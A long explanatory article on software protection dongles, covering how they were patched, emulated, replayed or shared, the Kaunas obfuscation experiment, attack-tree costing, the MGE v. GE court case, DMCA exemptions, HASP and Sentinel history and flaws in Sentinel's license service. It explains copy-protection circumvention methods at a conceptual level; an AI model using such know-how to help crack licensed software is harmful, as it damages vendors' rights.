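# Software protection dongles: how they were emulated, and whether running code inside them held up better

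## What a software protection dongle is and what it must withstand

A software protection dongle is a small hardware device, usually plugged into a computer's parallel or USB port, that a program needs to run. Vendors ship one with each license they sell. Anyone can copy the program's files perfectly and for free, but copying the device takes effort and skill, so the number of dongles in circulation should limit how many computers can run the program.

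Vendors took up dongles when microcomputers created a mass market for software. Programs for older minicomputers could check the processor's serial number, but early microcomputers had none, so vendors had to add something unique to the machine. The textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020) describes what followed. In the late 1980s, games moved toward consoles with proprietary cartridges. Makers of expensive business software, such as computer-aided design (CAD) programs, replaced dongles with license servers, machines that each act as one dongle for a whole company network. Most mass-market vendors gave up on technical protection because dongles cost money, several on one computer could interfere with each other, and falling software prices made copying less tempting. For example, Borland sold its Turbo Pascal compiler for $49.95 in 1983, when a typical compiler cost about $500.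 By 2014, according to the lecture course *Software Protection* (Collberg, 2014), dongles protected only very expensive programs.

### The attacker owns the computer

With a dongle, the possible attacker is the computer's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The protected program runs on the customer's computer (the host), so the customer can stop the program at any instruction, read its memory, change its bytes, or replace the driver software that carries its messages to the dongle.

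The attacker may also have a genuine dongle. *Towards Efficient Software Protection Obeying Kerckhoffs's Principle using Tamper-proof Hardware* (Broadnax, Huber and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a hacker can have one or several, and defines success as a copy that runs without any. This is the right test because a paying customer can already run the program, and the damage starts when somebody produces a version that others can run without a dongle. It is a harsh test for the vendor, since only one skilled person has to succeed, and only once. According to Anderson, hobbyists raced each other to publish unprotected versions, and even licensed users often got hold of these because they were easier to back up and often more reliable.

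### Three designs and what they leave on the host

Take a program that reads the length of a beam and prints the load the beam can carry. Its one valuable line is the formula. With a presence check, which tests only whether the right dongle is attached, the program looks like this:

```
length = read_number()
if query_dongle(PRESENT) != 0xCA75CA75:
    stop("No dongle present")
print(840 / length - 3 * length)
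```

In Collberg's teaching example, the dongle always returns the same number. The host holds the formula, the test and the expected answer in readable form.

A challenge-response exchange makes the dongle's answer harder to fake. The program sends a fresh random number, and the dongle returns a value computed from that number and a secret. *Software License Management with Smart Cards* (Aura and Gollmann, 1999) proposes a version in which the device signs the number with a private key and the program checks the signature with the matching public key. Reading the program then reveals nothing that would help an attacker forge a signature, and a recorded response won't work for a new number. However, the formula is still stored in plain form on the host, a few bytes after the test.

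A key-holding dongle changes what the vendor ships. Symmetric encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and the same key turns the result back into the original. The vendor encrypts the formula before sale and puts the key in the dongle:

```
length = read_number()
formula = decrypt_with_dongle(9F 31 C8 04 ...)
print(run(formula, length))
```

The formula is now encrypted on the disk, but after the dongle decrypts it, it sits unencrypted in the host's memory, because the host's processor cannot run encrypted code. For large programs, vendors usually use key wrapping, since a dongle is too slow to decrypt megabytes. As Broadnax and colleagues describe it, the vendor encrypts the program with one key and encrypts that key with the dongle's own. The dongle decrypts only the short key, and the host's faster processor uses it to decrypt the program. The host's memory then contains both the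 program and its key.

A code-executing dongle keeps the formula to itself:

```
length = read_number()
print(compute_in_dongle(length))
```

Here the host sends the dongle a length and receives a load. The formula never enters the host's memory, even in encrypted form, unless the vendor stores an encrypted copy there and has the host send it to the dongle for each run.

Dongles that hold keys and dongles that run code both need a chip that can keep secrets hidden from the person holding it, and vendors found one in the smart card. A smart-card chip, the kind in bank cards and phone SIMs, is a small computer with its own processor and protected memory. It gets power and a clock signal from the reader and communicates over a serial line, one bit at a time. Outside software can send it a request and receive a result, but the chip has no command for reading out the key.

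### Four ways to defeat a dongle

Patching means changing the program so that it no longer needs the dongle's answers. In the presence-check version of the beam program, the attacker finds the comparison and alters it so that execution continues whatever the dongle returns. Anderson calls this a generic attack, in which the attacker goes through the software with a debugger and removes every call to the protection routines. Vendors can slow the attacker by scattering and disguising the calls. Patching alone does not work against the other two versions of the program, because deleting the call to the dongle also deletes the only source of the formula or of its result.

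An emulator is software that replaces the dongle and leaves the program unchanged. It is often disguised as the dongle's driver, and it returns what the dongle would have returned. If the dongle always gives the same answer, the attacker can record that answer once and send it back to the program, which is called replay. If the dongle uses a good challenge and response, the attacker needs the secret itself. People began to sell emulators, and Collberg reproduces an advertisement from a seller who offered them for HASP, Sentinel and "any protection", at prices that depended on the protection rather than the program.

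Emulation also threatens a code-executing dongle when the code inside is too simple. Suppose the attacker guesses that the beam formula has the form *a*/length − *b* × length. A genuine dongle returns 198 for a length of 4 and 54 for a length of 10, which gives two equations:

*a*/4 − 4*b* = 198

*a*/10 − 10*b* = 54

The equations have one solution, *a* = 840 and *b* = 3, so the attacker learns the vendor's formula without opening the dongle. A function with many special cases would take much longer to recover. The vendor's choice of what to move into the device therefore matters about as much as the decision to move something.

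A cheaper attack shares one genuine card among many computers instead of imitating it. Aura and Gollmann warned that pirates could modify the card reader's driver to send challenges over a network to that card. They suggested giving the checking software direct access to the reader hardware, but conceded that on some operating systems nobody could prevent pirates from intercepting the challenges.

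The natural attack on a dongle that holds a key is to copy what the dongle has decrypted. The attacker runs the program with a genuine dongle, saves the decrypted formula from memory, writes it into the program file in place of the encrypted bytes, and patches out the call. This defeats the protection without extracting the key from the chip. Broadnax and colleagues consider the attack impossible to prevent for any code that runs on the host. However, the attacker gets only the parts that were in memory, so a vendor can make collecting them tedious by decrypting a large program in small pieces, as needed.

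The last way is to extract the chip's secret, either by opening the chip and probing its circuits or by a side-channel attack, which infers the secret from power use, timing or emissions. This takes laboratory skill that the other three do not, but it also yields the most. An attacker who extracts the key from a key-holding dongle can build an exact emulator of it, and one who reads the memory of a code-executing dongle gets the missing code itself. The damage spreads further if the vendor gave every dongle the same key. Aura and Gollmann gave each card its own key, so that an online service could refuse a key it had already served, but they acknowledged that for software used offline, a single cracked card would let a professional pirate sell counterfeit licenses.

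### Secret keys and secret methods

Protection can depend on keeping a key secret or on keeping the whole mechanism secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. The principle fits dongles well, because every customer receives one and can study how it works. A vendor can replace a leaked key in its next product, but a leaked method exposes every program that used it at the same time, and the vendor has to design a new one.

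Broadnax and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all protection schemes in practical use still relied on secret mechanisms. They were not neutral, since they were introducing a rival scheme, but Aura and Gollmann had reached much the same view of their own design in 1999. Aura and Gollmann's protocol was public, and they proved that nobody could use it to multiply licenses. But the proof assumed that the check in the program stayed in place, and they could protect that check only with obfuscation, meaning code written to be hard to follow. They thought analyzing the program was probably an easier attack than analyzing the card.

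### Running the program where nobody can read it

The idea of keeping decrypted code away from the customer is older than most dongles. Robert Best (1979), in *Microprocessor for executing enciphered programs*, patented a processor that decrypts a program inside the chip, one instruction at a time, as it runs. He observed that microcomputers were cheap and had many anonymous owners, who could take them apart in secret. He called decrypting the program into ordinary memory "futile" because those owners could get at the wiring.

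Best had to find a cipher that kept pace with the processor. A stream cipher, which decrypts data in a fixed order, fails because programs loop and jump. Replacing each byte by another from a single table is fast, but easy to break. His solution was to make the decryption of each byte depend on where the byte is stored. In one version the chip holds three secret tables, S₁, S₂ and S₃, each a shuffled list of the numbers 0 to 255. If *c* is the encrypted byte and *h* and *l* are the high and low halves of its address, the chip computes

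*p* = S₃( S₂( S₁(*c*) ⊕ *h* ) ⊕ *l* )

where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The result *p* goes straight to the processing circuit. The same instruction at two addresses generally has two different encrypted forms, so counting common bytes no longer gives the tables away. The chip also scrambles part of each address before sending it to memory, which hides from an eavesdropper one of the values needed to attack the formula.

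Best held that the method could be public as long as the tables stayed secret, and each chip could have its own tables. This applied Kerckhoffs's principle to software protection four decades before Broadnax and colleagues did. Best also saw that the chip must refuse to execute unencrypted instructions from outside, since an attacker could otherwise patch the program with their own code. For physical protection he proposed opaque glass, resin, and tables held in battery-powered memory that would be erased if an intruder cut a wire. He did not consider any of this unbreakable. He aimed to make recovering the program at least as much work as writing it again, which was an inventor's estimate and a lower standard than a cryptographer would accept.

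Five years later, Best (1984), in *Cryptographic decoder for computer programs*, patented something closer to a key-holding dongle. A separate chip decrypted the program, and a conventional processor ran it from conventional memory. Paying customers received a "permit code", an encrypted key that worked in only one decoder. This design was far easier to fit into an existing computer, but it exposed the decrypted program in memory, which the 1979 design had avoided. Best tried to compensate by having the chip insert random errors into the decrypted program and correct them on the way to the processor, so that a copy taken from memory would be faulty.

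Aura and Gollmann argued in 1999 that copy protection is theoretically secure only if the vendor delivers the code encrypted and a tamper-resistant processor both decrypts and executes it. If either step happens on the host, the attacker can read the code, and can then save or change it. Vendors could not require customers to own such processors, so in practice copy protection would always be partly "security by obscurity". In their view, encrypting the program and keeping the key in a token, such as a card, was just another way of obscuring the check.

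Cryptographers have since proposed ways to scramble a program with provable guarantees about what its text reveals, but Broadnax and colleagues point out that these are far too slow to use. They add that even fast scrambling would not be enough without a physical component taking part in the execution, because an attacker can always copy software exactly, and the copy will run however unreadable it is.

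A dongle avoids Aura and Gollmann's practical objection because the vendor can put the tamper-resistant processor in the box with the program. However, the processor is very small. Broadnax and colleagues call moving code into the dongle nearly perfect in theory but inefficient in many cases, so a vendor has to choose the few functions that take a long time to guess, need little computation, and are essential to the program.

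## Dongles that only prove they are plugged in

In a presence check, the whole program stays on the host and the dongle only identifies itself. The first dongles worked this way. Thales makes dongles, yet its marketing page *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy* calls this type of security "easy to break". A better-made dongle would not help much, because an attacker can target the program instead.

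### Why encrypting the traffic does not help

Suppose the vendor encrypts the messages between the program and the dongle. The program then works roughly like this:

```
reply = decrypt(read_from_dongle())
genuine = (reply == EXPECTED)
if not genuine:
    stop("No dongle present")
```

The encryption makes the dongle harder to emulate, but it protects only the first line. The program still has to decrypt the reply before testing it, and the test produces a single true or false value. One jump instruction acts on that value, and an attacker who patches the jump doesn't need the encryption key, the expected reply or a dongle, however strong the cipher is.

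Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius (2011) make this argument in *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods*, then test what follows from it. They note that some vendors advise customers to call the dongle from many places in the program and at random moments, but they think this would add only a few minutes to an attacker's work. They report no timing for an attack on such a program, and their guess is probably too low for a large program with well-disguised checks.

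They saw two ways to strengthen a dongle. The developer can hide the calls to it well enough that an attacker cannot find them, or make the program stop working properly without them. The second way needs a dongle that runs code. They expected such a dongle to be very hard to break but did not test one. Dongles that could not run code were still popular, so they asked whether ordinary hiding tools could protect one.

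### The Kaunas experiment

The dongle was a DLP-D, a USB device from DLP Design with a unique identification number and 128 bytes of memory for the customer's data. The team wrote a small command-line program in C++, C# and Java versions. Each version read the number, compared it with a copy stored in the program, and stayed locked if the dongle was missing.

The choice of language matters because C++ compiles to processor instructions, which are slow to read. C# and Java programs usually ship in an intermediate form that widely available decompilers can turn back into something close to the original source code.

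The team then added obfuscation, which makes code hard to follow, and packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it in memory when it starts. They obfuscated the C# program with Dotfuscator and Crypto Obfuscator, and the Java program with ProGuard. They packed the C++ program with a trial version of SoftwarePassport and switched on its anti-debugging features, which try to detect analysis tools and shut the program down. They also used Crypto Obfuscator to make a C# version that was both obfuscated and packed.

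These are the approximate times they needed to get each version running without the dongle:

| Protection | C++ | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongle only | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Dongle and obfuscation | not tested | 3 minutes (Dotfuscator), 8 minutes (Crypto Obfuscator) | 7 minutes |
| Dongle and packing | 15 minutes | not broken | not tested |

Obfuscation did little because it cannot hide the program's calls to the dongle, which are what the attacker is looking for. A program makes these calls through a library of functions that the dongle maker supplies. An obfuscator can rename everything the developer wrote, but if it renamed the library's functions, the calls would fail. The dongle maker publishes those function names in a programming guide. In the beam program from the previous section, obfuscation might hide the load formula quite well, but an attacker can skip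 the check in front of the formula without understanding the formula itself.

Packing hides the library calls too, at least while the program is on the disk. At first the packed C++ program would not run under analysis. The team got past the anti-debugging and the packing with free software from the internet, some of it written for older versions of the packer. The unpacked program differed from the original in detail but did the same job, and the check was as easy to find as before. Unpackers already exist for almost every well-known packer, so the team recommended a custom packer, though they doubted that developers would pay for it.

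The packed and obfuscated C# program was the only one they could not decompile. They attributed this to not having the right tools and knowledge, and thought an attack would eventually succeed. That prediction is plausible, since a packed program has to unpack itself to run, but they report no further attempt on the program.

The times deserve little weight. The program was tiny, and the attackers had written it themselves, so they knew how the check worked and had very little code to search. The C# program took less time to break with Dotfuscator's protection than without it, which suggests that the attackers were getting quicker with practice. The team also concluded that even inexperienced attackers could do this, but they didn't test any. They say that breaking a dongle-only program can take "few hours in extreme cases", but their slowest run against one took about ten minutes. An expensive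 design program with hundreds of checks would surely take longer. But the reason obfuscation failed applies to a program of any size that calls the dongle through the maker's published library.

### Putting a price on an attack

Four years earlier, a group at the dongle company Eutronsec had tried to measure such things more systematically. In *Security Strength Measurement for Dongle-Protected Software*, Piazzalunga, Salvaneschi and colleagues (2007) wanted to model the security of a protected program as a sum of money. They compiled catalogs of attacks and defenses and combined them in an attack tree.

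An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into alternative routes, each made of steps with a cost. The costs along a route add up, and a sensible attacker takes the cheapest route. Take the beam program again, with invented numbers. Finding the check takes 2 hours and changing it takes 1. Working out the dongle's messages takes 10 hours and writing an emulator takes 20. The cost of running the program without a dongle is then

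min(2 + 1, 10 + 20) = 3 hours

or $300 if the attacker's time is worth $100 an hour. If the vendor now encrypts the messages and makes the emulator three times as expensive, the cost becomes

min(3, 90) = 3 hours

so the vendor has paid for encryption and gained nothing. A tree like this tells a vendor which defense to buy next, provided that the hours are right.

Piazzalunga and colleagues checked their model against a field test in which people cracked protected programs, and the measured results were close to the model's. Liutkevicius and colleagues, who summarize this work, object that the published account of the test gives only the defenses and the cracking times. That makes it hard to judge whether the match would hold for other attackers or programs. A dongle company also had a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

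Researchers have not settled on a better way to measure the strength of software protection. The survey *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) found that researchers most often measure the burden a protection places on its user and seldom measure its strength, even in papers from leading conferences and journals. It attributes this to a lack of established methods for evaluating strength. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) still estimates strength from a model of the attack, with a separate formula for each kind of step. It also mentions a fairer trial than the one in Kaunas. In the ASPIRE research project, two outside testers attacked three test cases that the project's own experts had protected.

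### A cracked dongle in court

A lawsuit in Texas involved a dongle in commercial use. MGE UPS Systems made uninterruptible power supplies, which keep critical equipment running during a power cut. Technicians serviced some of them with two MGE programs, Pacret and Muguet, and could perform certain critical procedures, such as recalibration, only with this software. This account comes from *MGE UPS Systems Inc v. GE Consumer and Industrial Inc* (2010), a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

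The programs would not start fully without a dongle on the laptop's serial port. Each dongle had a password, an expiration date and a maximum number of uses, so it limited use of the license as well as proving that it existed. After starting, the software exchanged a second set of messages with the power supply to confirm that MGE had made it.

Years after MGE introduced this system, hackers published general instructions on the internet for defeating hardware keys. A cracked copy of the software skipped the start-up check and ran without limit, because a program that no longer reads the dongle cannot detect that the license has passed its expiration date or use limit. The second check did not stop a rival service company either, since its technicians were working on genuine MGE machines.

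A dongle with its own clock has the same weakness. Liutkevicius and colleagues describe a 2007 paper in which Jozwiak and Marczak designed a hypothetical device of this kind for time-limited licenses, then showed that it could be bypassed by disabling the program's repeated checks or by imitating the clock.

The rival in the MGE case, Power Maintenance International (PMI), serviced several brands of power supply and at first hired MGE to do the software work on MGE's machines. Some time before June 2000, a group of PMI employees got at least one copy of the software from an unknown source. General Electric (GE) bought PMI in 2001, and MGE sued in December 2004. GE and PMI admitted that a former employee's laptop contained hacked MGE software and that employees had used it five times between June 2000 and May 2002. MGE alleged 428 uses, some of them after a court had ordered the companies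 to stop. The cracked software ran without a dongle, which would have limited the number of uses.

MGE relied partly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected this claim twice, for different reasons. In its first opinion, on July 20, 2010, it reasoned that MGE's dongle only kept the program from starting and did not stop anyone from reading or copying the code, which MGE had not encrypted. Since the dongle did not guard against copyright infringement, the court held that getting around it did not break this law. On that reasoning, a vendor who relied on a bare presence check could hardly have used the DMCA against anyone who removed it.

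The court withdrew that opinion and issued a narrower one on September 29. It dropped the argument about unencrypted code and based its decision on who had removed the check. The court held that the DMCA's ban covers circumvention but not using a program after someone else has cracked it. MGE had no evidence that anyone at GE or PMI had altered the software, so the claim failed. Running the cracked copy could still infringe copyright, but a vendor who wanted to use the DMCA's ban had to find the person who cracked the program, and MGE could not even establish where PMI's copy had come from.

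A jury had awarded MGE $4,624,000 on its other claims, copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets, but the appeals court reversed the award and left MGE with no damages. MGE had originally asked for more than $100 million, but the trial judge threw out the testimony of its only damages expert as poorly supported. Its remaining evidence of damages was a one-page bar chart of PMI's total revenue from 2001 to 2004. Only about 10% of PMI's power-supply service business came from MGE machines, and the chart did not separate that part from the rest. The appeals court did uphold a permanent injunction against further use of the software, partly because the laptops of two witnesses who had admitted using MGE's software or trade secrets were never recovered.

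### When owners could legally bypass a dongle

The ban on circumvention also affects paying customers. If a dongle breaks and its maker has gone out of business, the customer owns a program that won't start, and removing the check could break the law. Congress anticipated such problems. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can lift the ban for particular classes of works if it interferes with lawful use. Supporters of an exemption had to prove their case again each time.

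Dongle users benefited from the first exemption to the ban on circumventing access controls. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, it ran from October 28, 2000 to October 28, 2003 and covered programs and databases whose access controls failed because of malfunction, damage or obsolescence. The next exemption named dongles. The Library of Congress' *Statement of the Librarian of Congress Relating to Section 1201 Rulemaking* describes it as covering programs whose dongles "prevent access due to malfunction or damage and which are obsolete", so a dongle had to be both broken and obsolete. In 2006 the Librarian defined an obsolete dongle as one that was no longer manufactured, or for which a replacement or repair was no longer reasonably available on the market.

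That exemption was due to lapse in October 2009, but the Librarian extended it until the next decision, which was published in the Federal Register and took effect on July 27, 2010. Joseph Montoro of Spectrum Software had asked for a wider exemption that would include dongles that still worked but were incompatible with a newer operating system, and dongles made for parallel ports, which were disappearing from computers. The software industry accepted a renewal but opposed any expansion. The Librarian renewed the exemption and refused the additions for lack of evidence, since parallel ports were not yet obsolete and Montoro had not shown in enough detail what caused the operating-system problems. The decision also noted that nobody had produced evidence of harm to the market for dongle-protected software since 2000, which is unsurprising because the people entitled to use the exemption had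 already bought the program.

The exemption allowed an owner to bypass a dead dongle, but a separate part of the law still prohibited offering circumvention as a service, and an exemption could not change that. Most owners would have needed help, such as a ready-made emulator, but the exemption did not protect the person who sold it.

The exemption for dongles ended on October 28, 2012, when a new list of eight exempted classes took effect without it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2012) states that an earlier exemption creates no presumption in favor of a new one. Dongles are also missing from the rejected proposals listed in IP-Watch's *US Makes New Exemptions to Digital Millennium Copyright Act Provision* (2012), so it seems likely that nobody asked to renew the exemption.

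Some institutions later regained a similar right. For the 2018 round, the Software Preservation Network and Library Copyright Alliance requested an exemption for preserving old software, and listed dongles among the protections that archivists needed to get past. The Librarian granted much of the request, according to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2018), which had helped prepare it. The exemption covers eligible libraries, archives and museums, and a later decision let them give researchers off-site access to preserved software, according to the Association of Research Libraries. The exemption looks set to continue, since the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces a plan to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for medical device repair, which would extend the others to October 2030. The preservation exemption does not cover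 a company that only wants to keep using a program whose dongle has died.

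## HASP and Sentinel keys and the emulators that replaced them

Over four decades, the makers of HASP and Sentinel keys gave them memory, secret functions and encryption, partly to make them harder to imitate. Meanwhile, sellers advertised emulators for several generations of both.

### From two rivals to one product

Rainbow Technologies, founded in 1984 and based in Irvine, California, made Sentinel. Aladdin Knowledge Systems, an Israeli company founded a year later, made HASP, which stands for Hardware Against Software Piracy. Early keys in both lines plugged into the parallel port, which most computers used for a printer.

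By September 1996 Rainbow was selling developers a kit with one working SentinelSuperPro key and a CD-ROM of tools for adding it to a program. Its press release, Rainbow Technologies' *New SentinelWizard GUI is Breakthrough Implementation Tool For* (1996), quoted an industry group's estimate that piracy had cost developers over $15 billion in sales. A few years later Rainbow put its share of the much smaller dongle market at 42%, with nearly 30 million keys sold, and cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that the whole market would reach $150 million by 2006.

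The two lines came together through a series of takeovers. SafeNet, a security company in Maryland, bought Rainbow in 2004. SafeNet and Rainbow Technologies' *SafeNet and Rainbow Announce Special Meetings of Stockholders* (2004) scheduled the stockholder votes on the merger for March 15. The investment firm Vector Capital bought Aladdin in 2009 and merged it with SafeNet in April 2010. The French company Gemalto agreed to buy SafeNet in 2014, and Thales bought Gemalto in 2019.

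These are the main changes to the keys themselves, with the dates by which each was on sale:

| Key | On sale by | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelSuperPro | 1996 | Answers computed inside the key |
| HASP HL | 2004 | A built-in engine for AES, a public encryption standard |
| HASP SRM | 2009 | Encrypted traffic, separate AES keys for different parts of a program |
| Sentinel HL | 2024 | A smart-card chip and, on some models, the ability to run part of the program |

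Sentinel HL replaced the older HASP keys, and Thales promises in *Sentinel HASP* that the new key works with programs written for the old ones. Developers can also order it in a configuration for SuperPro or for Hardlock, another former Aladdin line. This compatibility helps customers whose old key has failed, but it does not make an old program more secure. The program still sends the queries its developer wrote years ago and accepts the same responses, so an emulator that worked before the new key came out will still work.

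### Where an emulator's answers come from

Collberg gives students a simplified model of a HASP key with a password, an identification number, a counter, a small memory, a clock, a random-number generator and an encryption function. The program logs in with the password and then requests one of the other items. An emulator that replaces the key has to return the same responses, and how hard that is depends on where the responses come from.

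Readable memory is the easiest to imitate. Suppose the vendor of the beam program moves the two numbers in its load formula into the key:

```
a = read_dongle_memory(0)
b = read_dongle_memory(1)
print(a / length - b * length)
```

Storing the numbers 840 and 3 in the key's memory is better than a presence check, because an attacker who deletes the calls to the key also loses the numbers. But the program reads both numbers from the key every time it runs, so an emulator with a copy of the memory gives the same results, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the numbers mean. The password adds little protection, because the program must contain it to send it to the key.

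Vendors responded with keys that compute with a secret that cannot be read out. Rainbow Technologies, announcing USB versions of its Sentinel keys, said that the program sends queries and the key evaluates each one and responds. Copying the key's readable memory is no longer enough to reproduce its responses. However, the program has to recognize a correct response, and if it contained the secret function, an attacker could extract it. The simplest solution is for the developer to send the key some queries before sale and store them in the program with the key's responses.

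An emulator can then work from recorded answers. A longer list of questions makes an incomplete recording unreliable. Say the program stores 1,000 questions and asks 20 random ones in each session, and the emulator has answers to 950. The chance that it can answer all 20 is about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it would fail in nearly two sessions out of three. A business that depends on the program would find that useless. But the questions are all somewhere in the program, so a longer list costs the attacker time without closing the gap. A fresh random question closes it, provided that the program can check an answer it could not have produced, as it can with the digital signatures that Aura and Gollmann proposed. Sentinel HL supports two suitable kinds of public-key cryptography, but the developer has to use them, and the check itself remains open to patching.

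An attacker who works out the secret function needs no recording at all, because the emulator can compute the answer to any question. Collberg's model shows how badly a weak function can fail. Its encryption function combines the program's number *x* with a fixed secret *K*, using the same bit-by-bit comparison ⊕ as in Best's patent:

answer = *x* ⊕ *K*

Applying the operation twice cancels it, so *K* = *x* ⊕ answer. If *x* is 01100101 and the answer is 11010111, then *K* is 10110010, so a single exchange is enough to find the secret. Collberg chose this function to keep the example short, and real keys used more complicated ones. But as long as a maker kept its function secret, customers had to trust the maker's claim that it was strong.

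AES largely ended that kind of guesswork. Its method is public and its security depends on the key, which in these products is 128 bits long. That allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and an attacker who tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. So an emulator maker who wants the key has to extract it from the chip or find a leak somewhere else.

### What AES did not fix

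Aladdin's HASP HL key receives encrypted strings from the program and decrypts them with AES. A developer usually encrypts the strings once, before sale, so every copy of the program sends the same ones and the correct replies never change. An emulator can then replay those replies without containing the AES key or performing any encryption. When HASP HL launched, Tech Monitor reported that it decrypted the strings "in a way that cannot be imitated", but that is true only for someone who lacks the AES key and has never seen the strings decrypted.

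The next version made recording harder. Aladdin's *SRM Solution offers hardware- and software-based protection* announced an encrypted channel between dongle and program to prevent "middle layer attacks", in which software sits between the two, as an emulator disguised as a driver would. Thales later described dongles that use a new encryption key for each communication session. Traffic recorded in one session is therefore useless in another, even if the program sends the same queries.

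This defeats an emulator that only replays old traffic. But the program has to decrypt the answers before it can use them, and it does so on a computer the attacker controls. The attacker can look there for the decrypted answers, or for the secrets the program uses to set up the channel.

Thales' reply to the second danger is white-box cryptography, which spreads a key through large tables of precomputed values so that the program can use the key without it ever appearing in memory as a readable number. *Sentinel HL Hardware Protection. Redefined*, a Thales brochure dated October 2024, calls the company's white-box cryptography "proven to provide the highest level of protection against hardware emulation" but does not cite the proof. Thales' technical manual, *Sentinel LDK Protection Process*, makes the more modest claim that random encryption of the traffic "inhibits" emulation. That word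 seems about right to me for the whole sequence of improvements, each of which removed an easy way to build an emulator and left a more laborious one.

### What the envelope adds

Most developers do not want to write all these exchanges by hand, so vendors supply a tool called an envelope, which encrypts a finished program and adds code to decrypt it when the dongle is attached. Envelopes resemble the packers in the Kaunas experiment, which leave everything needed for unpacking inside the program, but decrypting a program in a well-designed envelope requires a secret that only the dongle holds.

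When the user starts such a program, the added code runs first, has the dongle decrypt the program or its key, and then starts the decrypted program. The developer gets the benefit of a dongle that holds a key without rewriting the program.

Thales says the benefit is that a pirate "would need physical access to the key dongle at least once". This protection is limited because starting the program once with a genuine dongle puts decrypted code in the host's memory, where an attacker can copy it. Thales' manual page *End-User Keys* indirectly confirms this. It describes AppOnChip, a special feature for selected fragments of a program that only the key decrypts and executes. The host has to run everything else.

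An envelope can still slow copying, for example by decrypting the program in pieces. But thousands of programs may use the same envelope, and an attacker who learns to remove it from one has a head start on the others, so vendors have to keep changing it. Aladdin (2003) announced an upgraded envelope for Windows programs that October and said it improved its tools periodically to stay "several steps ahead" of threats. Such an upgrade helps only copies that developers protect with it afterwards, not those already on customers' disks.

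HASP SRM let a developer protect a program once and decide later whether each customer would get a hardware key or a software key, which is a license file tied to one computer. This was convenient but may have weakened security, because the same protected program had to work with both keys and so could not rely on anything that only the hardware could do. If a vendor sold both versions, an attacker could presumably choose the software key and avoid the chip.

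### The trade in emulators

Evidence about the trade comes mostly from people with something to sell. The emulator advertisement that Collberg reproduced named HASP4, HASP HL, SentinelSuperPro and Hardlock, and promised "100% perfect" results. Supposedly nobody could imitate the HASP HL key's answers, so the seller, Aladdin or both were exaggerating. The seller might have kept the promise without breaking AES, by recording the answers that each program needed. That would explain why buyers had to send the name of their program to get a quote.

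According to Flexera's *What licensing technology is most effective*, emulators have existed for "just about as long as the dongles themselves". Flexera sells competing license software and was recommending online activation instead. Thales, which makes dongles, concedes that pirates can make a program behave as if its dongle were present, and that a skilled person might defeat a simple dongle in a couple of hours. This admission carries more weight than a rival's criticism, although Thales was using it to promote its more advanced keys.

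None of these statements is backed by a test or a sales figure. They make it very likely that working emulators existed for the older keys, but they are weak evidence of how many people used them or how well emulators handled the newer keys. Emulators did not ruin Aladdin's HASP business, whose revenue rose from $38.1 million in 2000 to $50.7 million in 2004. Without emulators, revenue might have risen faster, or customers might have bought fewer keys because they saw less need for a stronger model.

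The evidence that honest customers needed a substitute is better, because they described specific problems to the US government. The most striking case in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2003) is an immigration office in Nebraska. Its dongles had failed in the past, and their manufacturer had gone out of business. The immigration office wrote that if the dongles had stopped working, production of travel documents would have halted indefinitely, and that switching to new software would have taken too much time and training.

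Other customers already had a broken key:

- One had paid $12,000 for a program whose dongle was defective. The software company referred the customer to a dealer who did not answer the phone.
- An ambulance company's dongle-protected software crashed whenever it opened a dial-up connection. The software company and the dongle maker had known about the problem for some two years without solving it.
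- A US business used a program from an English company that had stopped supplying dongle drivers and offered only an expensive upgrade.
- Another customer had waited three months for a replacement.

Opponents of the exemption did not dispute these accounts, but the accounts were few, and the Copyright Office described some of the evidence as anecdotal. Much of it came from Joseph Montoro, whose clients included the immigration office and who therefore had a business interest in a wider exemption. Some vendors charged as much for a replacement key as for the program, so even fully licensed customers had a reason to look for an emulator.

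Age creates the same need, as Montoro argued in his later request for a wider exemption. Collberg points out that a dongle with a battery will eventually need a new battery. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, reported in 2003 that new computers no longer had the ports some dongles needed. Brant's *Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle* describes a program that looks for its dongle only on the computer's first parallel port, and few computers today have a parallel port.

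A lost key is harder to judge because anyone can claim to have lost one, and nobody can disprove it. The Copyright Office refused in 2000 to cover lost dongles for this reason. An emulator seller cannot tell a customer who lost a key from a pirate who never bought one, since both would send the same request, and the emulator would work equally well for both. So even if somebody measured the emulator trade, its size would not show how much piracy there was.

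### Security holes in the license software

A dongle usually needs supporting software on the customer's computer, and a flaw in that software can harm even customers who don't want to copy anything. Besides a driver, Sentinel keys came with a license service, a background program that passes messages between the key and the protected software. *A silver bullet for the attacker* (2018), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian security company's industrial systems team, reported 14 vulnerabilities in this service.

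The researchers had often found the service, hasplms.exe, while testing the defenses of industrial customers. Software vendors such as ABB, General Electric and HP used Sentinel in their products, and some estimates put the number of such companies at 40,000. Kaspersky arrived at a figure of millions of users only by assuming that each company had 100 customers, but a 2011 market study had put Sentinel's share of the license control market at 40% in North America and over 60% in Europe.

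Several of the flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into an area of memory than the area can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the processor run their own code. One such flaw was in the part of the service that loaded language packs, the files that translate its web interface. An attacker could exploit it over a network, and their code would run with Windows' highest privileges, as the service did.

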